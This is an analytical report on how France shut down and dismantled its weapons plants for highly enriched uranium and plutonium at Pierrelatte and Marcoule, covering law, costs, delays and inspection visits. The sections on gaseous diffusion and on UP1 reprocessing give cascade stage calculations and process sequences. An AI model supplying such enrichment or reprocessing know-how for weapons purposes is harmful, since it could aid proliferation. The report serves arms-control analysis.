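Parliament approved the closures but did not ban the production of fissile material by law. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la programmation militaire* (1996) is the military programming bill as the National Assembly passed it on 7 June. Its first article approves an attached report on defence policy for 1997 to 2002, which states that the "high plant" at Pierrelatte and the plant at Marcoule "seront fermées" (will be closed). The preceding sentence of the report uses a stronger verb for the Pacific test installations, which are to be dismantled. None of the bill's six articles forbids anyone to make fissile material.

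France soon made the halt to testing that Chirac had announced in January an international obligation by ratifying the test ban treaty and the protocols to the Treaty of Rarotonga, which makes the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone. It could not do the same for its halt to fissile material production because no cutoff treaty existed. Rocard expected the negotiations in Geneva to fail and feared that a treaty open to all would legitimise the Indian, Israeli and Pakistani arsenals. He suggested that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states quickly conclude a treaty among themselves and leave the other three to bear the consequences of refusing even to cap their arsenals. Such a treaty would have bound France and Britain to what they were already doing, but the five never concluded one.

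Chirac's decision also did not provide for inspection of the plants. An international committee under the IAEA's auspices measured radioactivity at the Pacific atolls from 1996 to 1998, but did not inspect the plants. Foreign diplomats did not see Pierrelatte and Marcoule until 2008.

France had recently shown that a presidential moratorium may not outlast the president who declared it. When Mitterrand suspended nuclear testing in April 1992, he wrote to President Bush that he might "go back on this decision" if other states did not follow or if circumstances changed. Other states did follow, and Mitterrand kept to the suspension until he left office, but his successor ended it within weeks. The halt to fissile material production had the same legal form, so a sceptical government had good reason in 1996 to ask what would stop the next president from reopening Pierrelatte.

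### Why France dismantled its plants

Bourgois (1998), in *A Statement by H.E. Joëlle Bourgois*, told a meeting of NPT members in Geneva that other nuclear powers had also announced an end to production, but that France "has taken the risk" of dismantling the plants. She argued that production could not physically resume at the two sites, even if a sudden change in the world made it necessary. She was describing the intended result, since by her own account the final shutdown work would only begin that year. But she was right that dismantling would give other governments an assurance that did not depend on who was president.

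She did not name Britain, which five months later reserved its right to resume production outside safeguards. Neither government explained why the two chose differently. The most convincing explanation is that Britain was still using its plants for electricity, tritium and civil reprocessing, which it would have had to give up if it had dismantled them in 1996. Workers were already taking apart the diffusion plant at Capenhurst, Britain's one large plant with no remaining use.

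France had kept its military and civil plants more separate than Britain had. Pierrelatte's HEU had little use outside the weapons programme, the three plutonium reactors had been shut for over a decade, and La Hague could handle the civil reprocessing. France also kept the Célestin reactors, so it could still make tritium. It therefore lost little that it still wanted by dismantling the plants. But dismantling left France less protected against a future shortage of HEU than it would have left Britain, because the United States supplied Britain with HEU on a large scale and France had to rely on its own stock.

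### The claim to be the only one

By April 2010 France had closed its plants for making fissile material for weapons and removed much of their equipment, but it had not finished dismantling them. In a paper that month it described itself as "the only State to have closed and dismantled all of its facilities" for this purpose, but details in the same paper contradict this. Work at Pierrelatte was due to finish that year, the second phase of dismantling the Marcoule reactors was to run from 2020 to 2035, and UP1 would also take until 2035.

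The word "all" is also wrong, because the paper's list of Pierrelatte, the three plutonium reactors and UP1 leaves out other reactors that made plutonium for weapons. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the Célestin reactors made 700 to 800 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium alongside their tritium, and Phénix, an experimental fast-neutron reactor, made about 340 kilograms for the weapons programme. Together that is roughly 15% of the weapon-grade plutonium France is thought to have produced. Some of France's early power reactors contributed too. The Célestins shut down only in December 2009, four months before France submitted the paper.

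Sixteen days later, in the second paper, France made a narrower claim. It said it was the only nuclear-weapon state to have decided to dismantle its facilities "dedicated to" making this material, and to have carried out the decision. This wording is easier to defend because it excludes Phénix and the Célestins, which had other main purposes, although "carried out" was still premature for Marcoule. The claim is correct when France is compared with Britain, where Sellafield's B205 plant, which had once separated plutonium for warheads, was still reprocessing fuel in 2010.

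## How was the Pierrelatte enrichment plant taken apart?

By the end of 2010 workers had removed all the enrichment equipment from Pierrelatte, decades before France expected to finish dismantling Marcoule. France had chosen the Pierrelatte site in 1958, built the plant from 1960 to 1964 and brought its four units into service by 1967, when production of highly enriched uranium began.

The fullest account of the dismantling is *D&D of the French High Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (Behar, Guiberteau and colleagues, 2003), by engineers at the CEA, which owned the plant, and Cogema, which ran it. They wrote it soon after the main phase of the work began, so some of the quantities and dates are plans. They also had a commercial interest in their methods, which they recommended for an American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

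### How gaseous diffusion works

Uranium is a metal, but a diffusion plant needs it as a gas, so the plant uses uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when gently heated. Each molecule has one uranium atom and six fluorine atoms. All natural fluorine atoms have the same mass, so the molecules differ in mass only because of their uranium. A molecule containing uranium-235 has a mass of 349 atomic mass units, and one containing uranium-238 has a mass of 352.

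At the same temperature, lighter molecules move slightly faster on average, so they hit the barrier more often and more of them pass through its pores. Average speed varies inversely with the square root of mass, so the lighter molecules are faster by a factor of √(352/349), or about 1.0043. In the ideal case, one crossing raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 0.43%.

To get a useful result, engineers link many such steps, or stages, in a chain called a cascade. Chambon, Bonnetaud and colleagues (2014), in *The D&D program of GB1 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, describe the three main parts of a stage at the civil plant next door. A compressor drives the gas, a vessel called a diffuser holds the barriers, and a heat exchanger removes the heat of compression. Gas that crosses the barrier moves up to the next stage, while the rest returns to the stage below, where it has another chance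 to cross.

Natural uranium, at 0.711% uranium-235, has a ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 of about 0.00716 to 1. In uranium enriched to 90%, the ratio is 9 to 1, about 1,257 times higher. If every stage multiplies the ratio by 1.00429, the cascade needs ln 1,257 ÷ ln 1.00429 stages, or about 1,670.

A real plant needs more stages than the ideal separation factor implies, because that factor applies only to the first gas that crosses a barrier. As lighter molecules leave, the remaining gas becomes poorer in uranium-235, and so does the gas that crosses later. Some gas also flows through the larger pores without separating. In addition, the uranium enters above the bottom of the cascade. At the civil plant, it entered in the middle, according to ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority. The stages below that point recover uranium-235 from the waste stream and do not enrich the product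 further.

### Four units in series

Pierrelatte had 2,096 stages, about a quarter more than the ideal number. The engineers grouped them into cells, as the table shows.

| Unit | Cells | Stages per cell | Stages | Floor area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 8 | 480 | 51,000 |
| Medium | 48 | 8 | 384 | 33,600 |
| High | 20 | 16 | 320 | 12,700 |
| Very high | 57 | 16 | 912 | 22,700 |
| Total | 185 | | 2,096 | 120,000 |

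The low unit had less than a quarter of the stages but more than two fifths of the floor area. Each of its stages took up about 106 square metres, compared with 25 in the very high unit. The lower stages had to be larger because they handled far more gas, most of which was uranium-238 that would be removed as waste.

In theory, 480 ideal stages could enrich natural uranium to about 5.3%, but the low unit's real stages fell short of that. Kanazaki (2009), reporting from the site for the Hiroshima newspaper *Chugoku Shimbun* in *Nuclear weapons can be eliminated*, put the unit's actual product at 2 to 3%.

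Cogema shut the low and medium units in November 1982 and ran the two upper units until June 1996. France was therefore making HEU with well under half of Pierrelatte's floor area when Chirac announced the halt. After the 1982 closure, the upper units must have received uranium that was already enriched, from stock or from another plant. By the ideal calculation, their 1,232 stages would have needed uranium enriched to about 4.4% to reach 90%.

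### Emptying the cascade

The defence ministry asked the CEA and Cogema to run the dismantling together, and they signed their first contract in May 1997. The CEA chose a single programme for all four units, which made the waste easier to manage than if it had handled the two units idle since 1982 separately.

Operators first pumped the remaining gas out of the equipment and filled it with nitrogen. Some uranium stayed behind as solid deposits, because uranium hexafluoride reacts with metal surfaces, leaving a thin coating, and with moisture from any air that leaks in. In the high and very high units these deposits were highly enriched, and enough of them in one place could have started a chain reaction while workers were handling the equipment.

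The operators therefore rinsed those two units with a gas that turned the deposits back into uranium hexafluoride, which they could pump out. Chambon and colleagues identify the gas as hot chlorine trifluoride, which removed up to 95% of the trapped uranium in their tests at the civil plant. Cleaning was easier at the military plant, where the stages were mainly aluminium and did not corrode. The steel at the civil plant had corroded, trapping uranium in the rust.

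Rinsing did not disable any equipment, so the upper units were probably still close to working order when it ended. Operators of diffusion plants use the same chemical during normal production, and a thorough rinse needs an airtight cascade, working compressors and people who know how to run them.

This first step took two years. The engineers spent much of the following period planning the rest of the work and testing each procedure, from removing equipment to destroying the barriers. They had almost finished these tests when the main work began in mid-2002.

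### Removing the equipment

The engineers divided each unit into a nuclear zone, which held the process equipment, and a clean zone, where there was no risk of contamination. The owners could sell material only from the clean zone, because French rules classed everything from the nuclear zone as radioactive waste, even parts that had never touched uranium. They therefore could not sell tonnes of very pure aluminium.

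Workers then cut the cascade into pieces small enough to move and gave each piece a bar code. The four buildings stood up to a kilometre apart, and some workshops and stores were as much as three kilometres away, so Cogema designed outer packaging for moving the diffusers across the site. Compressors, heat exchangers, valves and pipes went to two decontamination workshops, one for the low and medium units and one for the high and very high units. An 800-tonne press later flattened the metal to save space at the disposal site.

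The work was less hazardous than at Marcoule because the uranium enriched at Pierrelatte had never been in a reactor, except in one cell of the medium unit, which operators had used for an experiment with reprocessed uranium and then isolated. The rest of the equipment contained no plutonium or intensely radioactive fission products. Workers still had to guard against uranium dust, chemical residues and, in some auxiliary buildings, asbestos.

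In early 2003 the programme employed 250 people, 100 from Cogema's group and 150 from subcontractors. Fewer than a tenth were experienced staff whom managers had identified as essential. Behar and colleagues wrote that people trained to design and run nuclear plants found it hard to accept the idea of taking one apart.

### Crushing the barriers

The diffusers went to a new workshop that Cogema had installed in part of the low unit's building. Before opening a diffuser, workers measured its gamma rays to determine how much uranium-235 it still held. Each diffuser already had a bar code, so they could track that uranium through every later step. The measurements and tracking protected workers against an accidental chain reaction and gave the owner a record of where the material went.

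Workers next took the barriers out of the diffuser, sent the empty shell for decontamination and crushed the barriers. They mixed the rubble with concrete and sealed it in 220-litre steel drums. The French disposal site for this kind of waste accepted drums containing less than 0.1 grams of uranium-235 per litre, or 22 grams per drum, and the engineers set their own maximum at 20 grams.

The engineers used a computer program to combine rubble from all four units so that each drum held as close to 20 grams of uranium-235 as possible. A drum filled only with rubble from the low unit would hold little uranium-235, while rubble from the very high unit could reach the limit before the drum was full. Mixing the rubble reduced the number of drums and the cost of disposal.

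The crushed barriers were expected to fill 5,000 drums, each holding at most 20 grams of uranium-235, for a total of at most 100 kilograms. That is not a trivial amount, since the IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its rough measure of the material needed for one bomb. But anyone who wanted 25 kilograms would have to break open at least 1,250 drums. Based on France's final figure of 1,330 tonnes of barriers, each drum would hold about 266 kilograms of rubble. Dissolving that rubble would also mix the enriched uranium with uranium from the lower-enrichment units, so a thief would have to enrich it again.

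### The step that ruled out a return

Pierrelatte reached O'Sullivan's threshold of practical irreversibility when workers crushed the barriers. The plant could have restarted after the shutdown and probably after the rinse. Removing the diffusers was a more serious step, but workers could in principle have used the bar codes to put intact diffusers back in their original places. Crushed barriers could not be reused, and they were the hardest parts to replace because a barrier needs vast numbers of extremely fine pores and must withstand a corrosive gas for years.

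Workers destroyed the barriers later than French diplomats implied. When Bourgois argued in 1998 that production could not physically resume, engineers were still testing how to destroy them, and nearly all the barriers must still have been intact. By the end of 2002, more than six years after the shutdown, workers had taken apart 30% of the cells but completely dismantled only 10% of the diffusers.

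It is not possible to say exactly when the dismantling became irreversible. The upper units mattered most, because France had made HEU without the lower two since 1982, but the workshop took barriers from all four units at once to mix them. For the upper units, the dismantling probably became irreversible some years into the main phase, well before the last diffuser went through the workshop.

### Why secrecy shaped the method

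The CEA wanted to destroy the equipment and keep its design secret. Behar and colleagues list confidentiality among the programme's requirements, and the barrier workshop also scrapped other classified parts. An intact barrier could help another state build a diffusion plant, so the CEA could not sell the diffusers or send them whole to a disposal site. Crushing the barriers left the plant unable to enrich uranium and destroyed the evidence of how France had made them.

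To protect secrets, the CEA also drew up a list of classified information and gave access to as few workers as it could, which saved money on background checks. François Bugaut, the CEA official who showed Kanazaki the low unit in 2009, said that even the arrangement of the equipment could help spread the technology. He could let her in because most of the equipment was gone. The CEA's precautions therefore also kept foreign observers away while workers destroyed the barriers, the most important step for disarmament.

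### Quantities, dates and cost

France gave the final quantities in its 2010 paper on the dismantling: 4,000 diffusers, 1,330 tonnes of barriers, 1,200 kilometres of pipe and 20,000 tonnes of very-low-activity waste.

Outsiders can check the number of diffusers against the number of stages that the engineers published seven years earlier. Two diffusers per stage would make 4,192, about 5% more than France's figure. One per stage, as in the civil plant, would make only 2,096. The military stages therefore probably had two each, and France probably rounded the total down, although some stages may have had only one. Both sets of figures came from the plant's owner, so their consistency does not prove that every diffuser was destroyed.

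The dismantling produced more waste than expected. In 2003 the engineers had projected 14,000 tonnes of very-low-activity waste, less than three quarters of the final figure. They had also expected 5,000 drums of what the French nuclear industry calls technological waste, such as used tools and protective clothing. The CEA says that all the waste has gone to permanent disposal sites.

The work also seems to have taken longer than planned. The engineers' ten-year schedule ran to the end of 2007, but the CEA finished in 2010. Grall (2011), a member of the French parliament who visited the site that December, nevertheless reported in *Rapport d'information sur la fin de vie des équipements militaires* that the programme had kept to its original timetable and announced budget. He does not say which timetable he meant, but it may have been a later one, since the 2003 schedule does not support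 his claim.

Kanazaki reported a cost of €600 million for Pierrelatte, a tenth of France's €6 billion figure for the whole programme. Pierrelatte was cheap compared with Marcoule largely because uranium that has never been in a reactor is only weakly radioactive, so workers needed little of the remote handling that fission products require.

### What still stands

In 2009 Kanazaki found the low unit's building, which she described as 900 metres long, almost empty except for stacks of white bags. The programme's first target was what the IAEA then called stage 2, at which some contamination may remain and the owner restricts how people use the site. The engineers meant to add further requirements, but not to go as far as stage 3, which allows unrestricted use.

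The buildings were structurally sound in 2003, but they did not meet all the newer earthquake standards, which limited their industrial use. According to Grall, after the equipment is removed, a final clean-up eliminates every trace of nuclear activity. The building then loses its nuclear status, and the owner can reuse it, demolish it or leave it as it is.

Little public evidence shows what France has done at Pierrelatte since 2010. The CEA describes the work that ended that year as a "first phase", covering the enrichment process and the associated proliferation risk, which implies that other work remained. Grall's list of defence installations for dismantling includes auxiliary facilities at Pierrelatte as well as the diffusion units. In slides from 2018, Gorgues, of the CEA, still listed Pierrelatte among the sites being cleaned up and dismantled, but did not say which buildings were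 involved.

ASNR's *Le démantèlement des installations nucléaires de base* (2026) says that dismantling Pierrelatte's diffusion units "will" produce a very large amount of very-low-activity waste. If the future tense is deliberate, much of the material is still in the buildings. But the sentence also covers several older plants, so it is weak evidence about the state of this one.

The regulator still places the diffusion units inside a "secret" nuclear installation, a legal category for sites that concern national defence and need special protection against proliferation, sabotage or the release of classified information. The status covers everything within a boundary if at least one installation there qualifies, so the empty buildings could have it without containing anything sensitive. The state removed four storage yards from the secret installation in 2016 and a fifth in 2017 and put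 them under the civil nuclear regulator, according to CLIGEET (2025), the local information commission for the site.

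## How far has the dismantling of Marcoule gone?

Marcoule can no longer make plutonium for weapons, but France is decades away from clearing the site. The cores of its three plutonium reactors still stand, its two tritium reactors closed only in 2009, and workers have yet to recover and pack some of the waste from its old reprocessing plant.

| Facility | Main purpose | Operated | State |
|---|---|---|---|
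| G1 | Plutonium | 1956–1968 | Fuel and main components gone, core in place |
| G2 | Plutonium and electricity | 1958–1980 | Fuel and cooling circuits gone, core sealed |
| G3 | Plutonium and electricity | 1959–1984 | As G2 |
| Célestin 1 and 2 | Tritium | 1967–2009 | Work planned until 2050 |
| UP1 | Reprocessing | 1958–1997 | Most process equipment probably gone, waste remains |

Dismantling is slower at Marcoule than at Pierrelatte because Marcoule handled irradiated fuel. Neutrons made the reactors' steel and graphite radioactive, and fission products contaminated the reprocessing plant. Workers must either cut up the most radioactive parts by remote control or wait for the radiation to fade.

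### Three graphite reactors

The G reactors ran on natural uranium, so France could make plutonium before it could enrich uranium. Natural uranium sustains a chain reaction only if some material slows the neutrons without absorbing many of them. Volant and Garnier, two of the CEA's communications managers, write in *Decommissioning, Dismantling and Disarming* (2012) that French engineers chose graphite because heavy water, the main alternative, was then hard to obtain in Europe.

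G1 started up in January 1956. The reactor held 100 tonnes of uranium, cooled by air at atmospheric pressure, and produced only 46 megawatts of heat. At about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, it would have made less than 14 kilograms in 300 days of running. G2 and G3, at 250 megawatts each, could each make more than five times as much, and together they also supplied 11 billion kilowatt-hours to the French grid.

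The CEA closed G1 in October 1968 and had removed its fuel and main components by 1987. Engineers used the building in the 1980s to test equipment for La Hague, and since 2014 its main hall has housed a public exhibition about dismantling (Garnier, 2016, *The INFODEM Information Centre at CEA Marcoule*). Visitors can walk around the hall without radiation precautions, but the graphite core is still in the building. Staff monitor the concrete around it, the tension of the steel cables that hold the concrete together and the humidity of the air around the cables.

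### What workers removed from G2

G2 is a concrete cylinder 34 metres long and 20 metres across, with walls three metres thick. It contains a 1,200-tonne block of graphite with 1,200 horizontal channels for fuel and 51 vertical shafts for control and safety rods. When the reactor was running, carbon dioxide at 15 times atmospheric pressure flowed through the core and carried the heat to exchangers outside the cylinder.

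The first phase of dismantling began in 1986, six years after the reactor closed. The last fuel went to UP1 for reprocessing. Workers then cut away everything outside the concrete, including 1,672 metres of cooling pipe up to 1.6 metres in diameter. Between 1991 and 1996 they melted 4,000 tonnes of metal from the carbon dioxide circuits in an on-site furnace and cast it into ingots, which eventually went to a disposal site in the Aube, in north-eastern France. Melting compacts bulky pipework and spreads any contamination evenly, making it easier to measure. Some of the 4,000 tonnes must have come from G3, which has the same design and went through the same phase, but none can have come from G1, which was cooled by air.

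Finally, workers closed every opening in the concrete with metal plugs. The CEA demolished the old control room in late 2009 and later turned the fuel-loading platform into a showroom.

The CEA began this phase in 1986, when France was still making plutonium for weapons elsewhere, so it started as the ordinary clean-up of two old reactors. It ended in 1996, the year Chirac announced the closure of the plants. France's *Démantèlement des usines de production de matières fissiles pour les armes nucléaires* (2010), the French text of its paper for the NPT review conference, states that the dismantling programme began immediately after production stopped, which is true of Pierrelatte and UP1 but not of the reactors.

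### Why the graphite cores remain

The CEA planned to start a second phase in 2020 and finish clearing all three reactors by 2035. One of its two reasons for waiting has largely disappeared.

That reason was cobalt-60, which forms when neutrons strike the small amounts of cobalt in steel. It emits penetrating gamma rays that would endanger anyone cutting up the metal inside the core. Volant and Garnier give its half-life as 5.2 years, so about 0.5% of the original cobalt-60 was left in 2020, 40 years after G2 closed. About 0.2% will be left by the end of 2026. Further waiting will reduce the dose to workers only slightly in absolute terms.

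The other reason is that France has nowhere to dispose of the graphite. Kanazaki reported in 2009 that the graphite required a new site for high-level waste, but Garnier classes it as long-lived, low-level waste. It contains carbon-14, which has a half-life of about 5,700 years, so it stays radioactive too long for France's surface disposal sites, which were designed for waste that becomes largely harmless within about three centuries.

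A law of June 2006 called for a graphite disposal site to open by 2019, but France still does not have one. EDF, the state electricity company, also has nowhere to dispose of the graphite from its own early power reactors, and it plans a new building at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux on the Loire to store some of it (ASNR 2026).

The CEA could also take the graphite out now, but it would have to build a store, move the graphite there and later move it again. *French Atomic Energy Commission Decommissioning Programme and Feedback Experience* (Rozain, Nokhamzon and Lecomte, 2009) lists avoiding the cost of such stores among the CEA's accepted reasons for delay. Meanwhile, the graphite remains in the concrete cylinders, which is cheap but depends on structures from the 1950s staying sound.

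EDF's plans suggest that the CEA's target of 2035 was unrealistic even with a disposal site. EDF has six shut-down graphite reactors and intends to dismantle one of them, Chinon A2, as a pilot. ASNR expects work on the vessel that holds its core to begin around 2033. EDF estimates that dismantling Chinon A2 will take 50 years and the other five more than 50, whereas the CEA had allowed 15 years for three reactors. Grall, the member of parliament who inspected Marcoule in 2010, expected the CEA to learn from EDF before resuming work on G2 and G3. If it does, the cores are likely to stay in place until the second half of this century.

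### The Célestin reactors

The two Célestins reactors ran from 1967 until the end of 2009, mainly to make tritium. France left them off its 2010 list of production plants.

Grall reproduced a timetable for the reactors from Areva, the company in charge of the work. Operators were to remove the remaining tritium by 2012, the used fuel by 2015 and the heavy water by 2017. Workers would take out the circuits and pools between 2016 and 2020, then dismantle the reactor vessels and complete the final clean-up between 2020 and 2050.

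The first steps seem to have run late. CEA (2017), a set of slides from September of that year, still lists the Célestins' heavy water among the ten main clean-up priorities across all the CEA's sites. The water is hard to dispose of because it contains tritium. The delay makes little difference to weapons production, since a reactor without fuel makes neither plutonium nor tritium, but resuming production would be easier with an intact vessel than with the stripped-down G reactors.

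### What UP1 did

UP1 opened in 1958 to extract plutonium from the fuel of the G reactors. From 1976 it also reprocessed fuel from EDF's gas-cooled power stations, and after 1992 it reprocessed only, or almost only, civil fuel. CEA's *TICE THÉMATIQUE 4* (2026), an exhibition panel, dates the end of UP1's military plutonium production to 1992, while Grall reports that the plant stopped handling fuel for defence in 1993.

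Workshops first stripped the magnesium-alloy casing from the fuel. The fuel then went into the dissolvers, large vessels of acid inside shielded concrete cells, and from there to solvent extraction. Further rounds of extraction purified the plutonium, and workers converted it to a solid in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the wall. Evaporators concentrated the remaining liquid waste, which went into tanks and, from 1978, to a workshop that melted it into glass.

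Extracting weapons plutonium from irradiated fuel requires every stage of the plant, from dissolver to glovebox. Without a dissolver, the fuel cannot enter the process, and without solvent extraction, the plutonium stays mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste. UP1 would therefore have become unusable long before workers removed the last vessel.

### How much of UP1 is gone

The dismantling programme covers eleven facilities. Five stripped fuel, extracted plutonium or treated fission products, and the other six mainly handled waste. Workers were to start in the less radioactive part of the chemical plant and leave the dissolvers and evaporators until last, according to Rozain and colleagues, who expected all the process equipment to be out by 2016 and the clean-up of the chemical plant to end around 2018.

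If workers kept to that order, they removed the equipment for purifying plutonium early. It normally stands in the less radioactive part of a reprocessing plant, because the first extraction has already removed most of the fission products. The gloveboxes are also easier to dismantle than the dissolvers, because plutonium's main radiation cannot penetrate their walls.

At least one dissolver was probably not dismantled on schedule. The CEA's 2017 slides list "dissolveur B" among the priority jobs at Marcoule and Pierrelatte. They do not name its plant, but they list the neighbouring pilot reprocessing plant separately, so it was most likely UP1's. A single dissolver could not have restored production without the extraction equipment, and the CEA's publications leave little doubt that most of that equipment had been removed. But the evidence is weaker than for Pierrelatte, because France gave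 final totals for the diffusers and barriers destroyed there and has given no comparable totals for UP1.

### Why the clean-up takes decades

Work inside the shielded cells is slow. The CEA developed a remote-controlled arm, MAESTRO, for especially radioactive equipment elsewhere, probably including the cells of Marcoule's pilot plant. The arm can hold 60 kilograms at a reach of 2.3 metres, and Rozain and colleagues expected it to cut and pack 80 kilograms of material a day, more than double the rate of existing tools. At that rate, ten tonnes of equipment would still take 125 working days.

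A reprocessing plant must also treat the waste from its own cleaning. Workers rinse pipes and tanks with chemicals before cutting them up, and the rinsing liquid becomes radioactive. At UP1, the glass-making workshop had to keep running after the chemical plant stopped so that it could treat the final rinses. Rinsing can fall behind schedule. Orano had planned to finish rinsing an old plant it owns at La Hague by the end of 2024 but did not, and in November 2025 ASNR let it restart three corroded evaporators for one more cycle, about a hundred days of operation.

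The largest remaining task at UP1 is probably the waste from its years of production. The site has old magnesium casings, drums contaminated with plutonium and similar elements, and fourteen bunkers for radioactive sludge mixed with bitumen. Workers have to retrieve this waste, find out what it contains and repack it to meet modern standards. Seven of the ten main priorities in the CEA's 2017 slides were at Marcoule, and most of those concerned old waste or tanks.

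Delays in retrieving this waste are a safety and financial problem, but the waste would not help anyone make weapons plutonium in quantity.

### When will it end?

The end dates given for Marcoule (2035, 2040 and 2050) do not show a steady delay, because they do not all refer to the same work and did not appear in that order. Kanazaki reported 2040 for UP1 in June 2009, ten months before France gave 2035 in its conference paper. In 2011 Grall wrote that workers would largely finish dismantling UP1 around 2020 and go on removing waste until 2040. He gave 2050 for the Célestins.

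There is nevertheless good evidence of delay. A leaflet by the trade union Force Ouvrière lists UP1 among the projects that the CEA has pushed back beyond 2050. The leaflet is undated but must be from 2025 or later, because it cites delays identified by the nuclear regulator ASNR, which was created in January 2025. The union also complains that targets have been unrealistic since 2015, that costs have risen sharply and that the CEA may be quietly turning to "cocooning", or sealing plants and leaving them. A union has an interest in stressing management's failures, so the post-2050 date needs confirmation, but ASNR also finds that most of the civil dismantling projects it oversees are seriously late.

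One of those projects is Phénix, an experimental reactor at Marcoule that made some plutonium for the weapons programme and closed in 2009. In 2017 the CEA planned to finish dismantling it in 2045. ASNR now lists the expected end as more than fifty years away. The CEA must first remove the fuel, which will take until the early 2030s, and treat the sodium coolant, which burns on contact with air or water.

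No comparable official date is available for UP1 and the G reactors. They belong to Marcoule's secret nuclear installation, which ASNR does not oversee. CEA's *Rapport de transparence et sécurité nucléaire 2025* counts 18 facilities in this installation, which are covered in a separate annual report. It describes the dismantling of Marcoule's old defence and research facilities only as a programme planned over several decades. It adds that both ASNR and ASND, the defence nuclear safety authority, judged the site's safety broadly satisfactory in 2025.

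### What it costs

France's 2010 estimate of €6 billion, €2 billion of it already spent, is lower than the €6.7 billion total of the figures Kanazaki reported in 2009. Grall's report, which uses the CEA's own figures, widens the gap. The table compares the estimates in millions of euros.

| Facility | Press total, 2009 | Parliamentary total, 2011 | Still to spend in January 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
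| UP1 | 5,600 | 6,000 | 3,522 |
| G reactors | 500 | – | 448 (G2 and G3 only) |
| Célestins | – | – | 913 |
| Pierrelatte diffusion units | 600 | 676 | 73 |

Grall's total for UP1 alone equals France's figure for the whole programme. The simplest explanation is that French officials used the cost of UP1, by far the largest item, as a round number for the total. They may instead have relied on an older estimate, since the CEA had revised its costs in 2007.

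The €2 billion figure is also too low. If UP1 was to cost €6 billion in total and €3.5 billion remained, France had spent about €2.5 billion on it by the start of 2009, plus roughly €600 million at Pierrelatte. These sums may mix prices from different years, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than €1 billion.

A better total for the plants on France's list is about €7.2 billion, or about €8.1 billion with the Célestins. The larger figure still leaves out a share of the €1.6 billion that the CEA set aside for waste disposal and related work across its defence sites. It is also out of date, because the CEA warned in 2017 that final costs were rising.

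Only part of this money is a cost of disarmament, because UP1 spent 21 years reprocessing fuel for EDF as well as for the armed forces. In 2004 EDF and Areva paid lump sums into a dismantling fund to settle their share. The state was supposed to provide the rest but had paid nothing into the fund by 2010. From June 2009 the CEA had to borrow from another fund, meant for its civil plants, to keep the work going.

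The CEA has since moved to an annual state subsidy, which in 2017 was €740 million for clean-up at all its civil and military sites. Because the sum was fixed while more plants were closing and the opening dates of disposal sites kept slipping, the CEA gave priority to the most dangerous waste. Dismantling the G reactors can therefore wait, since they contain no fuel and need little attention.

### Is Marcoule dismantled?

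In 2010, France claimed to have dismantled all its plants. The CEA's 2026 panel is more careful about G2. It describes the reactor in 2020 as being at "an irreversible stage" of its dismantling, which means the core could still have been standing.

G2 and G3 probably met O'Sullivan's test of practical irreversibility by 1996. Running either of them again would mean building most of a new reactor inside the old structure. France would have to replace the cooling pipes, heat exchangers and control systems, make new fuel, and show that graphite and concrete from the 1950s could still withstand heat, radiation and high pressure.

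Workers have not destroyed G2's core or its shielding, which are arguably essential equipment too. This makes the case for G2 weaker than the case for Pierrelatte, where the crushed barriers cannot be repaired. But the surviving parts would be of little help to anyone rebuilding the reactor, because they are old, radioactive and designed around a system that no longer exists. UP1 has also been stripped, so plutonium made in G2 would have to be separated elsewhere.

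Marcoule has been dismantled in the sense that matters most for arms control, but it has not been taken apart. For UP1, as at Pierrelatte, the CEA aimed only for the IAEA's old stage 2, which allows some contamination to remain.

As at Calder Hall, graphite samples from the standing cores could show inspectors roughly how much plutonium each reactor made. That would help outsiders check any future French declaration of plutonium stocks. The evidence will be much harder to recover once workers cut up the cores and mix the graphite for disposal.

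## What did the foreign visitors of 2008 and 2009 see, and what could they check?

On 21 March 2008 Nicolas Sarkozy, Chirac's successor as president, went to Cherbourg to present *Le Terrible*, France's newest missile submarine. Most of his speech, *Presentation of « Le Terrible » Submarine in Cherbourg* (2008), dealt with defence reform and the need for nuclear deterrence. Near the end he said that France would cut its arsenal to fewer than 300 warheads and that he would "invite international experts to observe the dismantlement" of the plants at Pierrelatte and Marcoule.

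The Carnegie Endowment (2008) pointed out that France had last given an official figure for its arsenal 14 years earlier, so the invitation was part of a wider turn towards openness. Sarkozy said that disarmament depended on reciprocity, and asked the nuclear powers to commit to a plan of action by the 2010 NPT review conference. Under the plan, they would dismantle their test sites openly, stop making fissile material for weapons and start negotiating the cutoff treaty. He did not ask them to dismantle their production plants, but the European Union did in December 2008, when France held its presidency. Within five days of the speech, French diplomats had circulated it at the Conference on Disarmament with a *Letter dated 2008/03/25 from the Permanent Representative of the French Republic* (2008).

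### Three official visits

The CEA organised the visits with the foreign ministry. Representatives of more than 40 members of the Conference on Disarmament came on 16 September 2008, non-governmental experts on 16 March 2009 and foreign journalists on 3 July 2009. Volant and Garnier count thirty experts and twenty journalists, but France's *Letter dated 2009/03/27 from the Deputy Permanent Representative of the French Republic* (2009), written eleven days after the experts' visit, gives the number of experts as over 20. The letter is closer to the event, and thirty may be the number invited.

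At least one journalist came separately. Kanazaki published her report on the plants on 26 June 2009, a week before the press tour, and wrote that France had never before opened them to any news organisation.

Each group saw Pierrelatte and Marcoule's G2 reactor and UP1 reprocessing plant, apparently in a single day, although the two sites are about an hour apart by road. CEA staff planned the route, prepared the messages and obtained authorisations for places that had been highly classified. Such preparation is normal at a secret site, but it meant the host decided what the visitors saw.

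### What was on the route

Few of the visitors seem to have published an account, so Kanazaki's is the best guide to what an outsider could see. The CEA did not let her take photographs inside. At Pierrelatte it showed her the low unit, whose long building was almost empty.

The low unit was convenient to show, but France had gone on making HEU for years without it. A visitor who wanted to know whether France could still make HEU would have learned more from the high and very high units. Volant and Garnier write only that the official groups saw the former enrichment plant, so the groups may have seen those units too.

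At Marcoule, the G2 reactor made the strongest impression. Kanazaki thought its building looked like an ordinary ironworks until she went in and saw the enormous concrete cylinder. Visitors could see that the heat exchangers and cooling pipes were gone, but the graphite core was sealed inside, out of view. G2 had been shut since 1980, so its condition was little evidence of what France had given up in 1996.

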